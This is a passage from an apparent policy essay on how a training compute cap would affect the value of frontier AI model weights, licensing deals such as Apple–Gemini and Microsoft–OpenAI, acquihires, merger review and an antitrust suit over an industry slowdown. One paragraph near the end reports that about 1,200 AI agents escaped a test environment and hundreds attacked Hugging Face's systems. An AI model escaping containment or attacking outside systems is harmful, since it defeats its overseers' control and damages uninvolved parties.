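Apple's agreement with Google is mostly a payment for technology, since Google's researchers stayed at Google and there were no venture capitalists to pay off. The two companies announced the multi-year collaboration in January 2026. According to their joint statement (Google, 2026), the next generation of Apple's models will be based on Gemini models and Google's cloud technology, and will help power a more personal version of Siri, Apple's voice assistant.

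The companies didn't disclose the price. Fortune (2026) cites an earlier Bloomberg report of about $1 billion a year. heise online's *Siri 2.0* cites a *Financial Times* report that the agreement is a cloud computing contract worth several billion dollars over time. The two reports are consistent, since a few years at $1 billion a year would total several billion.

The form of the contract matters because a cloud customer pays for chips and electricity as well as for the model. If running Gemini for Apple cost Google $700 million a year, only $300 million would be left as income from the weights. The real split is unknown, and reports of where the models would run suggest different answers. According to *The Batch*'s *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, Apple was to get a version of Gemini with 1.2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), modified to run on Apple's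 own servers. That would leave Google with few running costs. A more capable model was to follow and might run on Google's servers.

Apple had both arrangements when it presented the new models in June 2026. It said it had built most of them for its own chips, but that the most capable one, for complex reasoning and tool use, runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud.

By then Apple was using Gemini to help train its own models, which was not what many people had expected. *The Batch*'s *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* quotes Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, as calling the new models "distillation-based, not a wholesale adoption of Gemini," meaning that they learned from Gemini's outputs. MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple's Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* describes the cloud models as Apple's own, trained on proprietary data and then refined with data from Google's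 frontier models. One of the models for phones and laptops has 20 billion parameters and uses between 1 and 4 billion at a time. A phone can run a small model that has learned from a large one, though it could not run the 1.2-trillion-parameter model.

Apple is therefore paying at least partly for the right to learn from Gemini. The earlier examples, in which owners sell answers to customers one job at a time, leave out this valuable use of weights.

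### Why the price looks so low

The iPhone has about 1.5 billion users, according to Fortune, so $1 billion a year is roughly 67 cents per user. That seems cheap for technology that Apple and Google, in a joint statement, called the most capable foundation for Apple's models.

One explanation is that Apple could use another supplier, which limited what Google could charge, just as the free model limited the price of the $10 one in the earlier example. OpenAI may not have been an option, since the *Financial Times*, as cited by 9to5Mac, claims it deliberately declined to supply Siri. But Anthropic also had strong models, and Apple has since arranged for developers on its devices to choose Claude or Gemini instead of Apple's models.

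Google may also have accepted a low price because it wanted access to Apple's users. Fortune suggests that this access was worth more to Google than the fee, and that Google might get a share of what users spend on products they find through Siri. That income could make up for a low price on the model.

Apple's payment is therefore a poor measure of what Gemini is worth to Apple, and might even be less than Google would charge a customer with fewer users. It is also hard to convert into a price for one set of weights, because Google keeps producing better models during Apple's multi-year contract. If Apple pays $1 billion in 2026 and another $1 billion in 2028, it will presumably have a different Gemini in 2028. The steady payment reflects Google's ability to replace its weights, whereas a buyer of exempted weights would get one model with no replacements.

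### How a cap would change Apple's contract

Suppose a cap stopped Google from training a better Gemini, but the law let Apple keep distilling the existing one. Once Apple's small models had learned most of what they could from it, Apple would have little reason to keep paying for distillation. It would still pay for the model in Google's cloud, but it might drop the rest of the contract.

Google would anticipate this and ask for more money at the start. Five payments of $1 billion at the end of each year are worth about $3.8 billion today at a discount rate of 10 per cent. If Google expected Apple to need only one year of access, it might ask for about that much up front. The payment would replace five years of income, but an observer might conclude that the cap had nearly quadrupled the price of a year's access.

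Aguirre's way of counting compute, which seems to be meant for safety, includes the larger model's training in a distilled model's total. This would lead to a different contract. If Gemini were over the cap but exempt, a new model distilled from it would also be over the cap, and Apple couldn't lawfully train it. Apple would have to keep using Gemini itself for any job its existing models couldn't do, rather than learning from it once, and Google could charge for every year of use until the cap ended.

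### Microsoft's copy of OpenAI's models

Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models in return for investments that began with $1 billion in 2019. Two renegotiations have changed those rights considerably.

In October 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that its rights to OpenAI's models and products would last through 2032. Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods in 2030, or earlier if an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the companies define as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. But Microsoft kept its rights to model weights, their architecture, and the code for running and fine-tuning them. Fortune (2025) reports that these rights cover the models OpenAI uses in its products, but not the weights of models it treats as research.

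The current terms date from April 2026. Microsoft (2026) says that its licence still runs through 2032 but is now non-exclusive. OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud company, and Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a share of its own revenue through 2030, at the same percentage as before but up to a total cap. (The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) describes Microsoft as keeping a non-exclusive licence after 2032. The companies' own wording is the safer guide.)

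The Irish Times gives the percentage as 20. It also reports that Microsoft used to pay OpenAI 20 per cent of its revenue from selling access to ChatGPT on Microsoft's servers. This was an actual royalty on a frontier model. If Microsoft sold $5 billion of access in a year, it would have owed OpenAI $1 billion and paid its running costs out of the other $4 billion.

The royalty isn't a clean market price either, because OpenAI was paying Microsoft 20 per cent of its own sales at the same time, and each company made other concessions in return. When the royalty fell to zero in April 2026, OpenAI gained the freedom to sell through Amazon and Google. It must have thought this freedom, together with the cap on its own payments, was worth more than the royalty. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times that the company had given up exclusivity "in return for certainty".

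Public accounts don't separate the value of the licence from the rest of the deal. Prior (2026), in the *Foreign Policy Journal*, reports that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from its arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026. That figure includes OpenAI's revenue-share payments, but OpenAI also buys cloud computing from Microsoft, and in October 2025 it agreed to buy another $250 billion of it.

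### Who would collect the rent on OpenAI's weights

Microsoft's licence would become much more important if a training compute cap exempted existing models, because both Microsoft and OpenAI could sell OpenAI's exempted models.

If OpenAI owned the illustrative model that is worth $5.7 billion to a sole owner, and the cap began in January 2028, Microsoft could sell the same model for five years, until its licence ran out. If the two competed on quantity during those years, customers would benefit, and each company would earn four ninths of what a sole seller would. After 2032 OpenAI would have the market to itself. At the rates in the earlier example, OpenAI's weights would be worth about $3.1 billion and Microsoft's licence about $2.1 billion.

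In practice, Microsoft might not compete hard with OpenAI. It owned about 27 per cent of OpenAI in October 2025, so if it cut prices to take sales from OpenAI, a fall in the value of its stake would offset part of its gain. The two companies might also keep selling the same model at similar prices, as Anthropic's partners did with Claude Sonnet 4.

The revenue share would also give Microsoft part of the rent through 2030. Suppose OpenAI earned $5 billion from the model and spent $3 billion to run it, leaving a rent of $2 billion. A 20 per cent share of revenue would be $1 billion, half the rent. Because Microsoft takes its share before OpenAI pays its costs, a fall in prices would hurt OpenAI more than it hurt Microsoft. If revenue dropped to $4 billion and costs stayed the same, Microsoft would get $800 million and OpenAI would keep only $200 million. The cap on total payments might end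 them before 2030, but neither company has said how high it is.

The draft treaty would also exempt OpenAI's unreleased models. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft's rights to models that OpenAI keeps for internal use are weaker and end sooner. In April 2026 OpenAI said it was winding down transfers of frontier research to Microsoft, except for what Microsoft needs to sell products. OpenAI could therefore own an exempted model that Microsoft had no copy of. But to earn much from it, OpenAI would have to sell it, and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would then presumably cover it.

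The October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI included a private cap on compute. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before OpenAI declared that it had built AGI itself, Microsoft's models would be subject to compute thresholds much higher than the amounts used to train the leading models of the time. The thresholds don't appear in the April 2026 announcement. They were presumably meant to limit what Microsoft could build from OpenAI's work, so there is some precedent for protecting an existing model's lead by restricting someone else's training compute.

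### If better models stopped arriving

These buyers all expected better models within months, so they paid less for old weights. A cap that slowed the arrival of better models would raise the price of existing weights above what the deals suggest, though not by much in every case. Suppose a tenth of Inflection's $620 million licence fee, or $62 million, was for the weights and the rest was for something else. Under the earlier formula, a cap makes weights about three times as valuable if their first-day earnings are the same with or without it. That would bring the value of Inflection's weights to about $195 million, which is still less than a third of the fee.

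A cap would also change the value of the staff. Microsoft, Google and Amazon hired people to build their next models, and a cap below the frontier would bar them from training larger ones. They could still make small models more efficient, and rivals of the exempted owners would pay well for that work. The draft treaty would restrict much of that research too, so a buyer might pay considerably less for a team under its rules. Weights could then make up a larger share of a start-up's price, even if the total fell.

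The CMA's view that technology keeps little value without its makers also depends on how fast competitors are improving, and a cap would slow them down. A buyer doesn't always need the original team just to run a model, since many companies host DeepSeek's models without having trained them. Inflection did need its former engineers for a while, but they were helping new staff take over a whole business at short notice. The makers would matter most to a buyer that wanted to keep improving an exempted model, because they know how they trained it and which attempts failed.

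A cap would make paying to remove a future rival less worthwhile, at least for a company that owned an exempted model. If Google feared in 2024 that Character.AI might one day build something better than Gemini, a cap below the frontier would have stopped Character.AI from doing so simply by using more compute, at no cost to Google. Character.AI could still have become a threat through better algorithms, so some incentive would remain.

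Under a cap, sellers would also be more reluctant to grant non-exclusive licences. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI could let a much larger company use their technology because they had little business left for it to take. An owner of excellent exempted weights who licensed them would create a competitor that could run as many copies as its chips allowed. A sole owner would refuse, as in the quantity model, and the buyer would have to bid for exclusive rights or for the company.

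## Whether a cap would lead to acquisitions, and how merger law would treat them

Firms would have two reasons to buy exempted models. A firm without one might need it because the cap bars it from training a strong model of its own, and a firm that already owns one might buy a rival to avoid competing with it. Regulators should worry mainly about the second kind of deal, because it would leave customers with one fewer supplier, while a purchase by a firm without a model would leave the number unchanged.

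### What an outsider would pay

Without a cap, an outsider with the necessary chips and staff has little reason to pay billions for existing weights if it can train an equally good model for $300 million. A cap below the frontier would remove that option, so the most the outsider would pay would depend on what it could earn from the weights.

But the owner can earn the rent too, so it won't sell the weights for less than they are worth to it. In the running example, the weights are worth $5.7 billion to a sole owner that earns $2 billion a year from them. Suppose a phone maker with more customers could earn $2.5 billion a year. At the same rates, the weights are worth $7.1 billion to the phone maker, and both sides would gain from a sale at any price between the two figures. A buyer that would earn no more than the owner has no reason to pay a price the owner would accept.

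The cap still makes such a sale more likely. If the model became outdated as fast as models do now, the phone maker's extra $500 million a year would be worth about $450 million in total, compared with $1.4 billion under the cap. Legal fees and months of negotiation are easier to justify for the larger sum.

Even so, most outsiders would probably rent or license a model rather than buy the company that owns it. If several owners have similar models, each has a reason to license its weights before the others do. Some outsiders could also make do with a free model. The leading owners would cost too much for almost anyone, because a buyer would also be paying for their staff, products and computing contracts. A small developer with one good exempted model and few customers is a more likely target.

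### When it pays to buy a rival

In the quantity model used earlier, three equal owners earn 0.0625 each. If one buys another, two owners remain and each earns 0.111. The merged pair is worse off, because the two earned a combined 0.125 before the merger. The owner that stayed out gains 0.049.

This happens because the merged firm sells less in order to raise the price. The two owners used to sell a quarter of a unit each, or half a unit together, and the merged firm sells a third. The remaining owner responds to the higher price by expanding from a quarter to a third. The margin rises from 0.25 to 0.333, but that isn't enough to make up for the merged firm's lost sales. Economists call this the merger paradox. It applies especially well to model weights, because a second model that does the same jobs as the first adds nothing to what the buyer can sell, whereas a second taxi medallion lets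 its buyer put another car on the road.

If there are only two owners, no rival is left to expand after they merge. Their combined earnings rise from 0.222 to 0.25, which in the running example adds about $630 million to the combined value of their weights. Without a cap, the same merger would add only about $200 million, because better models would soon end the monopoly.

An owner with two rivals might try to buy both. Total profit would rise from 0.1875 to 0.25, but the last rival to sell can hold out for most of the gain. The first rival should accept anything above the 0.0625 it earns. Once it has sold, the other earns 0.111 and will want at least that much. After paying the two rivals a total of 0.174, the buyer keeps 0.076, only slightly more than the 0.0625 it started with. Each rival would rather sell last, so the buyer might not get past the first purchase. In a market of five equal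 owners, four would have to merge just to break even.

Mergers are more likely to be profitable when models differ, because the merged firm still has two distinct products to sell. They are also more likely to be profitable when firms compete on price, because if the merged firm raises its prices, the remaining owner can safely raise its own a little instead of greatly increasing its output.

The table shows this for three owners, two of which merge. Where the models differ, each sale lowers a rival's price half as much as it lowers the seller's own, as in the earlier example.

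| How the three owners compete | Pair's profit before merging | Pair's profit after merging | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| On quantity, with identical models | 0.125 | 0.111 | −11% |
| On quantity, with different models | 0.222 | 0.223 | Under +1% |
| On price, with different models | 0.188 | 0.202 | +8% |

Customers treat the leading models as different products, so price competition between different models is probably the best guide to whether owners would merge. In that case owners have a fairly modest motive to merge, and a good free model would weaken it by limiting how far the merged firm could raise prices. The motive is strongest for two owners of identical models who compete on price, because they earn nothing before merging and 0.25 afterwards.

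An owner might also buy a start-up that is learning to match exempted models with less compute. In the earlier valuation, the weights were worth $5.7 billion if their advantage faded by 15 per cent a year and $2.9 billion if it faded by 50 per cent. An owner who could prevent the faster decline by buying one start-up would pay up to about $2.9 billion for it, even if it had hardly any sales. But the purchase would protect the weights' value only if nobody else was close to matching the models with less compute. It would also encourage other research teams to threaten the owner's advantage in the hope of being bought.

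### Deals that avoid a US merger filing

Under the US Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies must notify the government before completing an acquisition above a certain size. According to *AI Acquihires Under Fire*, a note by the law firm Mintz, the duty applies to purchases of "assets or stock". Employees are neither, and the agencies have long treated non-exclusive licences as ordinary contracts, though they treat exclusive ones as asset purchases. A firm that hires a start-up's staff and takes a non-exclusive licence can therefore get much of what a merger would give it without filing.

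The agencies can challenge a deal as unlawful even if the firms didn't have to report it. Under an anti-avoidance rule, the agencies must also ignore any device that firms use to avoid filing and look at the substance of the transaction.

British regulators can review a wider range of deals. The CMA, for example, treated Microsoft's hiring of the Inflection team as a merger. It cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to reduce competition much.

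In January 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said the agency was starting to look closely at licence-and-hire deals. He told an interviewer that no single rule could settle when hiring a team becomes an acquisition, and that the FTC might issue guidance but a formal rule might not be the best solution. Mintz doubted that much would follow, because the Trump administration generally wants to deregulate AI.

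Three Democratic members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote to the FTC and the Justice Department on 4 February, calling these deals "de facto mergers" and urging the agencies to "block or reverse" any that broke the law. They objected to the deals with Inflection, Adept, Character.AI and Windsurf, and to Meta's purchase in June 2025 of 49 per cent of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. Meta paid over $14 billion and hired Scale's chief executive. Google, which had been Scale's largest customer, and many other customers left because they saw Scale as part of Meta, and within weeks Scale had cut 200 jobs.

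Scale's customers could leave, but if Meta bought half of a company that owned an exempted model, the other firms renting that model might have no comparable alternative. They would then depend on a competitor, which could raise their prices or study how they used the model.

### Nvidia and Groq

The largest of these deals was in December 2025, when Nvidia, which dominates the market for chips that train AI models, took a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, which designs chips for running them. Jonathan Ross, Groq's founder and chief executive, moved to Nvidia with other senior staff. The senators put the price at $20 billion, while CNA's *DOJ probes Nvidia's licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* gives $17 billion. Investors had last valued the whole of Groq at $7 billion.

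The New York Times reported on 9 September 2026 that the Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia had tried to avoid antitrust scrutiny in its licensing deal with Groq. According to The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia's licensing deal with Groq*, the department opened the inquiry soon after the deal and has sent Nvidia a formal demand for information. The story's two unnamed sources said the department might fine Nvidia but probably wouldn't undo the deal, and might find nothing wrong.

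A fine alone would not deter many buyers. The maximum penalty for failing to file was a little over $50,000 a day in 2025, or about $19 million for a full year, which is roughly a tenth of 1 per cent of what Nvidia paid.

In its defence, Nvidia argues that the law is meant to encourage start-ups and leave inventors and workers free to pursue their dreams. This argument has some merit. Engineers may change jobs, a company may license its inventions to whoever it likes, and investors are more willing to fund start-ups if they can expect a large company to pay for the results. Groq has also survived. It still sells cloud computing, and in August 2026 it announced that it was raising $350 million, some of it from Nvidia.

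The senators' case is stronger when the start-up stops competing. For customers, Adept's deal was very much like a merger. Groq's deal looks more like real licensing, although Groq may not compete very hard with Nvidia after taking its money.

A training cap would change how these deals affect competition. At present, a start-up that loses its researchers to the buyer soon has an obsolete model. If its weights were exempt from the cap and better models had stopped arriving, the start-up could keep selling its model with a much smaller staff. The buyer could also sell that model under its licence from the start-up, so customers would have one more supplier.

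A sole owner would avoid creating that supplier by selling only exclusive rights or the whole company. Either sale would normally require a merger filing if the price was high enough, so the gap in the US rules might matter less under a cap than it does now.

### How regulators might judge a merger of owners

US agencies measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share of the market and adding the squares. Under their 2023 guidelines, they presume a merger is harmful if it raises the total by more than 100 points to above 1,800. With three equal owners, the total is about 3,300, and a merger of two raises it to about 5,600. With ten equal owners, a merger of two raises it only from 1,000 to 1,200, so this presumption would not apply.

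Merging firms often argue that high prices would attract new competitors. This argument fails if the law forbids anyone to train a competing model. Owners of existing models would have to argue instead that open models and models small enough to train under the cap already compete with theirs. They could point to the large share of tokens that open models now handle on OpenRouter. The antitrust agencies could answer that many customers kept paying for closed models when cheaper models scored as well. An owner that had told investors its exempted model was irreplaceable would also have trouble arguing that other models compete with it.

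In the quantity model, the only clearly profitable merger is one that creates a monopoly, and regulators would almost certainly oppose it. Purchases of newcomers are more likely to be allowed. If an owner with 50 per cent of the market buys a start-up with 1 per cent, the total rises by exactly 100 points, and the presumption requires a rise of more than 100. The $2.9 billion purchase described earlier could be a deal of this kind. The agencies could still object that the start-up would have become a serious competitor, but that would be harder to prove in court than a market share.

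Regulators may also have to deal with forced sales. A cap could leave an AI company with enormous computing contracts and no growth to pay for them. US law sometimes lets a rival buy a failing firm if there is no other suitable buyer. A firm with exempted weights would nearly always have another suitable buyer, since an outsider could run the model as soon as it had a copy and enough chips. A regulator would therefore have good reason to insist that the firm sell to the outsider.

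If regulators did allow two owners to merge, they could require the merged firm to license one of its models to a new competitor, which is much simpler than splitting up a factory. A legislature could go further and let an exemption pass to a buyer only with official approval, as governments already do with spectrum licences. If that rule covered any transfer of a copy of a model, staff moves and non-exclusive licences would be much less useful for avoiding review.

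### If the companies set the limit themselves

Obeying a government's cap is not a conspiracy, and US law generally lets companies lobby together for such a rule, however much they would profit from it. If the companies instead agreed on a limit among themselves, they could violate the Sherman Act, which bans agreements in restraint of trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight for companies considering such a pact, warns that a court could see the pact as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing legal protections for joint research would only partly cover it.

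A private limit should also produce smaller rents. It binds only the firms that agree to it, so an outsider with enough chips may still train a better model, and each member is tempted to cheat. But the members set the limit themselves, and they could choose one that suits the models they already have.

Six days after Amodei published his September 2026 essay calling for a slowdown, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a California court on behalf of other subscribers. They say the companies agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The loss they claim is the one a scarcity rent would impose on customers, who would pay the same price for a model that competition would have replaced with a better one.

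The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that all of them may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. But they argue that competitors can't "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to the complaint quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Their lead lawyer says AI could kill everyone if self-serving private agreements control its safety.

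The plaintiffs will have to show that there was an agreement. Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026), a Spanish-language commentary, reports their claim that Amodei's essay was an offer and that his rivals accepted it in public. Elon Musk's alleged acceptance was to share the essay with the words "Dario is right". This is weak evidence of an agreement, since people can agree with an essay without promising to do anything. The plaintiffs also point to a July statement in which senior staff at several laboratories described the pressure not to slow down alone, but that statement asked the government to act.

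OpenAI could say it had its own reasons to slow down. In July about 1,200 AI agents, most of them running one of its unreleased models, escaped from a test environment. Hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. OpenAI then paused some of its training, two months before Amodei's essay.

The rulings reported so far concern procedure. SpaceXAI tried to leave the joint case and take its users' claims to private arbitration, and the plaintiffs opposed this in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In November the judge refused to separate it from the other defendants (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The court has not yet decided whether the slowdown was lawful.

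### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei anticipated the legal problem and used his essay to ask the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). By October the request had apparently grown. Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) describes AI companies approaching Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

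Ferguson was hostile from the start, saying that companies wanting both regulation and an antitrust exemption were "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned firms writing the rules. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the exemption request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

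Ferguson is right that the combination of an antitrust exemption and regulation matters. An antitrust exemption alone would let the leading firms agree on a limit, but other firms could still overtake them. Regulation alone would bind everyone, but the government would choose the limit. With both, the leading firms might settle the pace among themselves while the law held back their challengers. That could give them the low cap, with a short list of exemptions from it, that would suit them best. This doesn't show that Amodei wants such a result, and the waiver he described covered only conversations.

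Most of the lawyers and former officials in the debate distinguish sharing safety information from agreeing on the pace of development. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks the law already lets firms work together on safety, so they need no exemption. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, has offered to meet any laboratory with a specific concern. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, he also alluded to a 2014 policy statement that allows rivals to share technical information about cyberattacks. That statement doesn't cover agreements about how fast to develop products or when to release them.

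David Lawrence, a former policy director at the antitrust division, defends such agreements. He argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the end, so an agreement to prevent one helps competition. Clubic's French report *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* contrasts his view with that of John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who thinks the companies put themselves in a difficult position by promising to slow down. Bergmayer suggests they should have promised to develop safety procedures together and let any delay follow from that.

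A 1978 Supreme Court decision is a difficult precedent for Lawrence's argument. A society of engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for safety. For this reason, one expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of anonymous answers from antitrust specialists, doubts that the agencies are allowed to weigh safety against harm to competition. Lawrence would presumably reply that a catastrophe would destroy the market too, so his argument is about competition as well as safety.

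Most of the specialists who answered the Chamber opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards.

Guidance would show companies when the agencies are likely to sue, but it would not bind the courts or stop subscribers from suing. Cooperating with the White House does not make companies immune either. The voluntary self-regulation agreement that Donald Trump signed on 29 September with the leading AI companies, including the four in the California case, gave them no protection from antitrust claims.
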